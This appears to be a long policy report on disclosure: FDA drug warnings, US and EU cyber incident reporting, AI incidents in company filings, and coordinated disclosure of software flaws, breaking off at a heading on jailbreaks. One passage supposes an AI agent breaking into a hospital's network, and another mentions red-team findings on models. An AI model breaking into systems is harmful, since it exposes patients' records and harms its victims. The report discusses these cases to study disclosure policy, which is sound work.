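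The antidepressant warning rested on a stronger kind of evidence, randomised trials. The FDA pooled trials in children and teenagers and found that those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour about twice as often as those who took a placebo (relative risk 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Most of these events were thoughts, not attempts. Clinicians in the trials also recorded suicidal thinking on a rating scale. Psychiatric Times reports that these ratings did not differ between drug and placebo, and that nobody has adequately explained the discrepancy. Side effects may have biased the event reports, for example by giving patients on the drug more reasons to talk to a doctor.

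Results in adults later supported the FDA's concern about young people. Three scientists, two of whom had worked on the adult analysis, describe its 372 trials and 99,231 participants in a 2026 defense of the warning in the policy magazine Regulation. Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times higher on antidepressants than on placebo. The drugs made no clear difference at ages 25 to 64 and appeared protective at 65 and older.

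The FDA issued several advisories about antidepressants in 2003 and 2004. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, and did not tell them to stop prescribing the drugs. But a New York Times headline from September 2004 read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". A parent who saw only that headline would have become afraid of the drugs and would still not have known what to do about a child's depression.

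*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), the best-known study of what happened next, used the records of 11 American health plans from 2000 to 2010. The researchers projected the pre-warning trend forward, left out the five quarters of the warnings and the heaviest news coverage, and compared the projection with the actual figures at the end of 2006. This method, called an interrupted time series, accounts for steady trends but can give wrong results if something else changes suddenly at the same time.

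The records did not reliably show which patients had attempted suicide, so Lu and colleagues counted patients who needed hospital or emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers.

| Age | People in the study | Antidepressant use | Psychotropic drug poisonings (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 1.1 million | −31.0% | +21.7% (4.9 to 38.5) |
| 18–29 | 1.4 million | −24.3% | +33.7% (26.9 to 40.4) |
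| 30–64 | 5 million | −14.5% | +5.2% (−6.5 to 16.9) |

The increases came to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The number of suicides did not change in any age group. Lu and colleagues suggest that the warnings left more young people with untreated depression, and that some of them attempted suicide as a result.

Some details of the study fit this explanation poorly. Antidepressant use fell by 35% among adolescent girls, more than the average for their age group, yet their poisonings rose by only 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the increase among adolescents was in boys. And when Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by any drug, the rise shrank to 13.9% among adolescents and disappeared among young adults.

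### The dispute over the poisonings

Critics mainly objected to using poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) summarises seven letters that challenged the study. Mad in America's *Here's the Real Data* (2014) quotes a response from the public health researchers Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael, whose paper Lu and colleagues had cited in support of the measure. In the researchers' data, the measure missed 60% of hospital cases of deliberate self-harm, and a third of the cases it did capture were not deliberate self-harm. They also pointed to five national data sources, none of which showed an increase in suicide attempts after the warnings.

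Poisonings could have risen about as much as they did among the adolescents in the study without any additional suicide attempts. If 67 of every 100 poisonings are deliberate and the other 33 rise to 55, the total increases by 22%. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that unintentional poisonings from stimulants had increased substantially, so the trend might reflect drug misuse.

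Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) conceded in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum* that the measure was imperfect. They checked it in three health systems with better records, where it captured roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts. Among adolescents, between 62% and 80% of the poisonings were deliberate. They argued that missing many attempts makes a change harder to detect but does not create a false one, and that their results showed a break at a date they had chosen in advance. This is a good answer to the complaint about missed attempts, but it is less convincing on accidental overdoses, because a sudden rise in those would look the same in the data.

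Ten years later, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reviewed the research in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (2024). They found 34 studies and kept the 11 that met their standards for reducing bias. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence that they did. Seven studies found abrupt falls in antidepressant treatment, of between 20% and 50%, according to MDedge, and three found that poisonings and suicide deaths began to rise abruptly after the warnings. HCPLive quotes Soumerai recommending that the FDA consider removing the warning or moving it out of the boxed section of the label. The review is not an independent check on the 2014 study, because Soumerai and Lu worked on both.

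The scientists in Regulation think the timing is wrong. By their figures, youth prescribing fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, while suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 29% among boys of that age. Prescribing had recovered by about 2011, but the steep rise in girls' suicides didn't start until 2013 or 2014. They also suspect that drug marketing, not the warning, explains much of the drop in prescribing. Several popular antidepressants lost their patents in those years, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. Suicide rates have many causes, so the scientists' figures can't rule out some harm from the warning, but they make it hard to blame the warning for the later rise.

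The warning's effect on suicide attempts therefore remains uncertain. There is better evidence that fewer young people took antidepressants, that some adults stopped taking them, and that doctors did not do the extra monitoring the FDA wanted. On that evidence, the warning mostly failed to do what the FDA intended, even if it caused no extra suicide attempts.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to correct an alarming claim. Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ, noted that the 2014 paper was among those that attracted the most online attention in the journal's history, far more than critical letters ever get. Many people who read that the warnings had backfired probably never learned that other researchers disputed this.

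### Other warnings

Reactions to drug warnings vary so much that neither case is typical. Dusetzina et al. (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications, covering 16 classes of drugs, and found that some communications had strong and immediate effects, while many had delayed effects or none. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the review's general findings partly reflect the antidepressant case. The review included only research published from 1990 onwards, which excludes most of the work on aspirin.

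In her slides *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2011), Dusetzina sorted the results by the kind of advice the FDA had given. Advice to monitor patients more closely had no large or lasting effect, even when the FDA repeated it. Advice not to prescribe two drugs together worked slowly, often after more than a year and several warnings. When the FDA advised against a drug for one group of patients, use fell in that group and in others. Doctors reduced their use of a drug faster if there was an alternative. Specific, repeated messages worked better than vague ones.

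These patterns fit both cases well. The aspirin warning gave parents a clear action to take, and they had a substitute for the drug. The antidepressant warning called for monitoring, which takes a doctor's time. For many patients the obvious alternative was psychotherapy, which is harder to get than a different pill. Studies cited by Lu and colleagues found that young people's use of other treatments did not increase to make up for the lost prescriptions.

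It is harder to tell whether a warning works better if it goes to prescribers or to patients. About half of the studies looked at boxed warnings, nearly half at public advisories and 29% at letters to health professionals, so some must have covered more than one type. Most relied on insurance or pharmacy claims, which can show that a patient stopped getting a drug but not whether the doctor or the patient made the decision. Dusetzina also reports that both patients and physicians were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations. Her co-author Caleb Alexander told American Medical News (2012) that the FDA should copy drug companies, which identify the doctors who prescribe the most and aim their messages at them.

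A Scottish study partly supports that idea. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compared warnings from 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. Evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning, which the paper links to differences in how regulators designed and distributed the two. It also cites American findings that warnings have more effect when they give prescribers clear instructions.

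Over-reaction is the most commonly reported harm of drug safety warnings. *Unintended Effects of Communicating About Drug Safety Issues* examined 26 studies in which a safety message probably had unintended effects, and the most commonly reported effect was that people took less of a drug or stopped taking it. One example is varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that its use in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38% after FDA communications about its safety. Some people who avoided the drug may have kept smoking, which was very likely worse for them.

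Patients may also switch to something no safer. Ross-Degnan and Soumerai (1993) found that when the painkiller zomepirac suddenly left the market, doctors replaced it partly with similar drugs and partly with other painkillers that had their own side effects and could be habit-forming. Parents who stopped giving their children aspirin were fortunate that the most convenient substitute did not cause Reye's syndrome.

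### What the public could do with AI findings

Neither drug warning gave anyone a means of attack, so the two cases provide little evidence about the danger of a leak. They are more useful for estimating how much harm a public warning prevents and how much harm people cause by over-reacting to it.

People who use AI products are best able to act on a warning like the one about aspirin. Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of children's medicines. It can tell parents to check the leaflet or call a pharmacist instead of asking the chatbot about doses. Parents don't need to understand the model to follow this advice, and the alternative is safer. The developer should publish the warning even before it knows how often the error occurs, because a parent who heeds a false alarm loses only a few minutes.

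A finding that the chatbot worsens depression in a few young users would be more like the antidepressant case. If teenagers saw only a headline linking the chatbot to suicide, some might stop using it and talk to nobody. A better warning would describe who is at risk, what they should do instead and when stopping might be harmful. The FDA tried something similar in 2007, when it urged people to weigh the risks of the drugs against those of untreated depression. Antidepressant use among adolescents recovered somewhat after 2008, but Lu and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the new wording or because the effect of the old warnings had faded.

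Deployers are in roughly the same position as prescribing doctors, since they decide which model a user gets and for what. The drug evidence suggests that a developer should not expect much from telling deployers to monitor a model closely. A request to switch off one function is easier for deployers to follow and for the developer to check.

Buyers need to know how a product compares with its alternatives. A hospital that read about the flaw in Fable 5 in June 2026 might have moved to another supplier, but Anthropic later found that eight other models could produce the same demonstration. The hospital would have paid to switch and been no safer, like a patient who replaced zomepirac with another risky painkiller. FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards is more useful to a buyer than a warning about one product because it makes that comparison.

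Users cannot reduce some AI risks by changing their own behaviour. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a careful user who stops using the model protects nobody, because the danger comes from other people. Citizens can still press for rules, and the aspirin case offers some evidence that this works. An advocacy organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the FDA for warning labels in 1982, sued it with the American Public Health Association, and told journalists about the delays. The court dismissed the suit, but Soumerai and colleagues report that pressure from such organisations and several senators helped bring about compulsory labels in 1986. The campaigners could do this because the studies were public and they knew what officials had held back. For an AI model, citizens would need to know that a dangerous result exists, how strong the evidence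 is and what the developer has done about it, but they would not need the test questions or the model's answers.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how people respond to a public warning sooner than the FDA can. Lu and colleagues had to reconstruct the response to the antidepressant warnings from years of insurance records. The developer can see within days whether people have stopped the risky use, ignored the warning or stopped using the product altogether, and can reword the warning if it has deterred users it wasn't meant to deter.

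## What governments, investors and victims learn after a cyberattack

Unlike a drug warning, a detailed public account of a cyberattack could help the attackers, who may still be inside the network, as well as other organisations trying to defend themselves. US law therefore gives different groups different information. Investors get a short public notice, people whose data was stolen get a letter, and a law that has yet to take effect would give the government a detailed confidential report.

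### One attack, four notices

Imagine a publicly traded company that runs twenty hospitals. On Monday morning its staff find their screens locked by ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files and demands money to restore them. By noon the security team has good reason to believe that the attackers also copied patient records. On Wednesday the managers conclude that the cancelled operations and repair bills will matter to shareholders. On Friday afternoon the company pays the ransom.

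| Recipient | Deadline | What the company must send | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity agency, in confidence (not yet compulsory) | Thursday noon for the attack; Saturday afternoon for the ransom | Affected systems, weaknesses exploited, defences in place, the attackers' methods, the ransom and where it went | Look for the same attackers elsewhere and warn other hospitals |
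| Investors, in a public filing | The following Tuesday | Nature, scope and timing of the attack; likely effect on the company's finances | Sell, hold or question the managers |
| Patients, by letter | Within 60 days of discovery | What happened, which data the attackers took, what patients should do | Freeze their credit, watch for fraud, sue |
| US health department, and local media if the breach is large | Within 60 days of discovery | A summary and the number of patients | Investigate and fine the company; spread the news to patients whom letters miss |

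The agency in the first row is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its deadlines come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA and now part of the U.S. Code. A company has 72 hours from the time it reasonably believes a serious incident has happened, and 24 hours from paying a ransom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, gives companies four business days, counted from the day they decide that an attack is material, meaning important to investors. The 60-day limit comes from the privacy rules under HIPAA, the federal health information law. State law adds more letters. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches of certain personal data, and the details differ from state to state, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose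 dangerous incidents?*

Suppose attackers got into a hospital's network through a remote-access account protected only by a password. CISA needs to know that, because other hospitals may have set up their accounts the same way. A shareholder mainly wants to know how long the operating theatres will stay shut. A patient, who can do nothing about the remote-access account, wants to know whether the attackers have her insurance number.

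### The report to CISA

As of November 2026, the hospital company could report to CISA but did not have to. Only federal civilian agencies did. CIRCIA's duties begin on the dates set in a final rule, which CISA has not yet issued. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the review was still pending on November 10. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, noted that the government had not released the final text, so companies don't know how much it differs from the proposal.

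The US government used to rely on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the shift toward mandatory reporting with two major attacks. In one, spies hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many government agencies used. In the other, ransomware halted the Colonial fuel pipeline. Voluntary reporting does little to stop companies from keeping quiet, because silence spares them embarrassment while the harm falls on the next victim.

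Under the act, CISA must immediately check each report for links to a continuing threat. Where it can, it must quickly send warning signs and defensive measures to those who can use them, without naming the victim. It must also pass the report to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. The U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security* requires CISA to publish much less detailed findings for the public, which combine many reports and identify no victim. The hospital company's rivals would therefore learn how the attackers got in but not which company they attacked, although in this case they could guess from the public filing.

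Congress added strong protections for the company that reports. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets them out:

- The report is exempt from freedom of information requests, both federal and state.
- No federal, state or local authority may regulate or penalise the company on the basis of facts it learned only from the report. There is an exception for authorities that accept CISA reports in place of their own.
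- Nobody can sue the company merely for having reported.
- No court or regulator may use the report as evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand to see it. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company created only to prepare it.

The hospital company's lawyers would value the last of these most, because they expect patients to sue. If the report could be used in court, they would replace "the account asked only for a password" with a statement that an unauthorised party had gained access, which is true but would not help other hospitals. If the report is protected from use in court, the security team can describe the mistake.

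Patients don't lose their case, because the protection doesn't cover records that exist for other reasons. Their lawyers can still demand the system logs and the emails in which someone warned about the account. The health department can still investigate using the breach notice it receives separately. A company that ignores CISA is worse off than one that reports, because the agency can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and may pass what it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors.

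The idea that candour requires confidentiality is older than CIRCIA. In 2002 Congress exempted information about critical infrastructure from records requests if a company volunteered it (U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information*, 2024), and companies that report voluntarily to CISA can still use that exemption. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites some evidence for the idea, from research in other safety-critical fields where the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on reporting incentives and on whether people had a confidential or non-punitive channel. But those confidential channels lasted because people who used them saw little harm come of it, and CISA does not yet have such a record with compulsory reports.

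Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether CISA does anything useful with the reports it receives. To help address this, the act requires CISA to brief congressional leaders every month, once the rule takes effect, on how many reports came in, what trends they show and how the government has used them. It must also publish how often it had to ask for information or issue a subpoena.

### What agencies do with the reports

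Official reviews have so far covered preparations more than results. GAO's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, a 2024 review by Congress's auditors, found that CISA's parent department had met the requirements due by that March and was addressing the difficulties it had identified. Nobody can yet measure how many attacks mandatory reports prevent, because companies have not had to file any.

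The clearest problem is duplication. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's account of a more recent GAO panel, describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Every report takes time from people who are also trying to restore the systems.

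CIRCIA lets a company skip the CISA report if it must send another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, provided the two agencies have an agreement to share it. But *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) points out that the proposed rule named no existing requirement that would qualify. The hospital company's SEC filing would be a poor substitute because it is public and leaves out most of what CISA wants. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final rule's text is not yet public, so companies cannot check how well it fits.

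Companies also warned CISA at public meetings in June 2026 that it would receive too many reports. The proposal covered nearly every organisation above small-business size in 16 sectors, and they could have to report incidents even if the affected systems had nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Fein and colleagues, who advise companies on these rules, report fears that low-value reports would inundate the agency. In November 2026 CISA changed its form to describe attacks in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. That should make large numbers of reports easier to sort, much as standard medical terms do for reports of side effects.

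The other complaint is that the reports could leak. A single break-in at the database could expose details of many companies' systems and of weaknesses they had not yet repaired. CISA has shown some willingness to ask for less in the first report, since companies must send updates later anyway. That seems sensible, because in the first three days CISA mainly needs the attackers' methods and signs by which others can recognise them, and a full map of the hospitals' network would add little.

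### The filing to investors

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, managers weigh how likely it is and how large the effect would be. The four-day deadline starts when they decide the attack is material, which they must do without unreasonable delay. The hospital company does not have to publish technical details that would hamper its repairs, and the attorney general can postpone the filing if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

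In early filings, some companies used the SEC's new heading for material cyberattacks to report attacks they had not judged material. Microsoft did so in January 2024, a month after the rule took effect. That May, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporate finance division, asked companies to report such attacks under a different heading. He was concerned that investors would mistake immaterial attacks for material ones, or the reverse. Companies had a reason to over-file, because nobody was likely to punish them for telling investors too much. But if they reported every minor attack under the same heading, shareholders would soon stop reading.

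Faster disclosure also tends to be less accurate. In February 2024 the insurer UnitedHealth filed a notice about an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, and blamed a suspected nation-state. The attackers turned out to be a criminal ransomware group. The filing still served its main purpose, because investors learned from it that a large part of the American health care payment system was down. But a hospital that used it to plan its defences would have prepared for the wrong attackers.

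Extortionists can use a duty to publish to press victims to pay. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although the disclosure rule was not yet in force. A confidential report to CISA does not give extortionists this means of pressure.

### Letters to the victims

A breach letter can prevent harm in two ways. The patient can freeze her credit, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in her name. The hospital company may also spend more on security beforehand to avoid the embarrassment of sending half a million letters.

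Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, measured the combined effect. States had passed their breach laws in different years, so they could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

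That is a modest gain, and the true figure could be higher. A letter makes people more alert to fraud, so some may have reported fraud to the commission that they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of the benefit. The data are also old, and criminals and banks have changed their methods since. The study also doesn't separate the two ways the laws could work. If most of the gain came from companies improving their security, the letters would be worth sending even if patients ignored them.

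Late notice and the type of data stolen limit what patients can do. If a letter arrives two months after the theft, the thieves have already had two months to use the data. Patients can replace a bank card, but they can't change a diagnosis, and if the attackers threaten to publish their psychiatric records, the letter does little more than warn them.

### Staged deadlines in Europe

European law balances speed and accuracy by requiring several reports, each more complete than the last. If the company also ran hospitals in the EU, they would probably come under NIS2, a directive on the security of essential services that each member country writes into its own law. The company would have to send the national cybersecurity authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning need only indicate whether the attack looks malicious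 and whether it could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, the company would have to send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage and any technical signs that could help others recognise the attack. A final report with the probable cause would be due a month after that notification.

Unlike the American agency, the European authority has a duty to answer the victim quickly, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and to give practical advice if the company asks. A victim such as a hospital has more reason to report early if it can expect help in return.

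The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets a lower threshold for telling regulators about a breach than for telling the people affected. Under Article 33, a company must tell the privacy regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under Article 34, it must tell the people affected without undue delay, but only if the risk to them is high. It does not have to tell them individually if the stolen data were encrypted, if it has since removed the high risk, or if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it can make a public announcement instead.

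If a thief took a hospital laptop with a list of names and appointment times, the regulator would probably hear about it, but the patients might not. Both would hear about the stolen psychiatric records. Patients therefore get fewer letters about trivial breaches and have less reason to ignore the ones they receive. The regulator also sees cases in which the company chose to tell nobody else, and it can order the company to inform the patients. American rules for investors have no equivalent check. The company alone initially decides whether an attack is material, and the SEC may never learn of an attack the company judged immaterial.

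The European Commission thinks regulators hear about too many small breaches. In November 2025 it proposed requiring a report to the privacy regulator only when the risk is high, extending the deadline to 96 hours and creating a single portal for the various notices. The higher threshold would reduce paperwork, but regulators would no longer see most of the borderline cases, where companies are most tempted to play down the risk.

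### AI incidents in company filings

No general rule in the United States requires a company to tell investors about an AI incident as such, so a company has to disclose one only if it meets the ordinary test of materiality. Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often companies disclose these incidents. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of these. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

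| Strongest disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The filing identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| The filing mentions only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| The filing describes a similar technology or type of harm in general terms | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 filings in that group used general language that covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved. For instance, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous medical advice might warn that its AI products "may produce inaccurate output". An investor could not tell from this warning whether the problem had ever occurred.

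*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk. The chance that a filing disclosed an actual incident showed no upward trend, so counting the passages would overstate how much more open companies had become about AI.

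The incidents that companies disclosed to investors had mostly cost a lot of money or involved lawyers. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes based on an algorithm's recommendations. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to a specific disclosure, and neither did any of the 57 errors by generative AI. Serious incidents may have been more likely than minor ones to lead to a specific disclosure (2 of 42, against 4 of 215), but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck.

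A company's size probably matters too. At the five companies with the most incidents (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon), 3 of 254 incidents led to a disclosure of the event or its legal consequences. At the other sixteen, 4 of 53 did, although General Motors accounted for three of those four. A materiality test would produce this pattern, since a loss that a small company must disclose to its shareholders may be immaterial at Alphabet. The test measures harm to the company's owners, who are usually not the people an AI system injures.

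These figures don't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. The database draws on news reports, so investors could have read about the incidents elsewhere, and the search left out press releases and calls with investors. The sorting also involved judgement. When a second person classified a sample, they disagreed with the first on all three cases in the legal category, and a recheck moved one of those cases into the top group, bringing that group to five. The study also can't count incidents that never became public, which are the ones where a filing would tell investors something new. It also had to exclude 243 incidents at private companies, which generally don't have to file such reports.

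*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing filings and cites the SEC's cyber rule as a precedent. This could make the general warnings more useful to shareholders. It would help people responding to an incident less, because the filing would still depend on what matters to investors and leave out the technical details.

The hospital company's other notices would not fill the gap either. Merken and Scarcella explain that an AI developer may have no clear duty to publish alarming behaviour it finds in a test if that behaviour has not yet led to a data breach, a loss to investors or harm to consumers. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, CIRCIA and the breach laws make the hospital responsible for reporting the attack, because it was the victim. The hospital can describe what it found on its own network, but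 the developer has the record of what the agent did and why. Unless the developer shares it, the hospital may be unable to tell CISA how the attack worked or tell its patients which records the agent opened.

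## Reporting software flaws and AI jailbreaks to those who can fix them

Someone who finds a software flaw before attackers do can prevent harm, but only by telling the right people first. Security researchers have argued for decades about who those people are. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software). AI developers have begun to use this method for jailbreaks, although it suits jailbreaks less well than software flaws.

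### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It sends the vendor a detailed technical description of the flaw, and the vendor then has 90 days to release a fix. Under the *90+30 policy*, Project Zero publishes the details at the deadline if there is no fix, but if the vendor releases one in time, it waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

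| What happens after the report | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| The vendor releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| The vendor gets a 14-day grace period and releases a fix on day 98 | Day 120 |
| The vendor has no fix by day 90 and none due within 14 days | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor releases a fix on day 5 | Day 35 |
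| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor has no fix by day 7 and none due within three days | Day 7 |

If the team waited longer than 30 days to publish a flaw's details, attackers would still study the fix to work out what it repaired. Most defenders lack the resources for the same analysis, so a long silence after a fix mainly hurts defenders (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists when the team reported software flaws and when they were fixed. The team reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on October 5, 2026, and Microsoft fixed it and released the fix to users on October 13. The volunteers behind FreeType, a program that draws fonts, fixed one flaw on the day they heard of it, while the graphics chip designer Imagination took 101 days to fix another. The team also discloses delays at Google, its employer. On November 3, six reports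 were past their deadline without a fix, and five of them concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones. The two oldest had been open for 231 days.

For more than ten years before Google Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. The change is large, but there is no comparison group, and vendors may also have become faster for other reasons.

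A vendor's fix doesn't always protect users immediately. If the flaw is in a graphics chip's driver, the chip company sends its fix to phone makers, who must build it into their own updates. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and announces a Project Zero trial to address it. Since July 2025, the team has published a short notice within about a week of each report, giving the vendor, product, date and deadline. A phone maker that sees the notice knows to ask the chip company about the flaw.

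The team usually refuses to send the full report to phone makers or other affected companies. When it shared reports confidentially in the past, it saw more risk of leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Downstream companies therefore get the same brief notice as the public. It isn't clear how much the notice helps them. For 46 of the 57 flaws listed as fixed in 2026, the team doesn't know when the fix first reached a user's device.

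Willis argues that the notice gives attackers nothing useful, because everyone assumes that complicated software has flaws. That is probably right for an attacker who would still have to find the flaw. An attacker who already knows about it might guess that it will soon be fixed and use it more widely before then.

### Labels for confidential warnings

When a warning has to go to people besides the vendor, the sender needs a quick way to tell them how widely they may share it. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on an email or at the top and bottom of each page. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from FIRST, an international forum of security teams, defines the current version. The examples below come from *Traffic Light Protocol*, by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

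| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Details of a secret data breach, told in a meeting to certain members of the victim's security team |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Advice on a new flaw that probably affects one organisation of national importance |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Advice on new malware aimed at one sector, sent to institutions in that sector |
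| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels | Steps to take against a recently disclosed flaw, sent to organisations that may have it |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Tips for working securely away from the office |

A recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the sender. But the labels rely on trust. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) tells US agencies to follow them but says they are not legally binding, and FIRST doesn't intend them to override freedom of information laws. The labels also don't expire, so a warning can stay confidential long after the danger has passed unless the sender adds an expiry date.

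The choice between the two amber labels would matter a great deal for a jailbreak, because plain amber lets an AI developer pass the warning to any client that needs it for protection, and a popular model may have many thousands of clients. A researcher who sends a working technique should choose the strict version, and the developer can then write a milder warning for its clients.

### What happens when a flaw becomes public

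Publishing a flaw pushes the vendor to fix it, but it also informs attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured the effect on vendors, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Early disclosure was not random, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of flaw that were disclosed early.

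The best-known figures on how attackers use software flaws before and after publication come from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012). Bilge and Dumitras took malicious files known to exploit published flaws and searched for them in the antivirus company Symantec's older records of program files downloaded on 11 million customers' computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, for 312 days on average. For 15 of the 18, these early attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

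The top of that range probably overstates the effect. The researchers counted downloads before publication and antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus software gets much better at detecting an attack once the flaw is known. But the number of different malicious files also rose at least 183-fold, and better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The 18 flaws were also unusual, because attackers already had working tools for them. Google Project Zero says that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could manage without the report. The study and Project Zero could both be right, but about different flaws.

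A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the two studies fit together. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of fixing a secret flaw on any given day, so the fix takes 100 days on average. At 10 attacks a day, 1,000 attacks happen before the fix. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait drops to 40 days. But if it also raises attacks tenfold, to 100 a day, 4,000 happen before the fix. In this example, publishing the unfixed flaw reduces total attacks only if the daily rate rises to less than 2.5 times its original level, which is close to the lowest increase Bilge and Dumitras found.

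This leaves out precautions that users can take once they know of a flaw, and attacks on people who never install the fix. Still, it suggests why a deadline works better than immediate publication or open-ended secrecy. The vendor hurries to fix the flaw before it is published, and in Project Zero's experience attackers get details of an unfixed flaw in fewer than one case in twenty. But vendors have to believe the deadline is real, so the team must sometimes publish a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed.

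### Why jailbreaks fit the method badly

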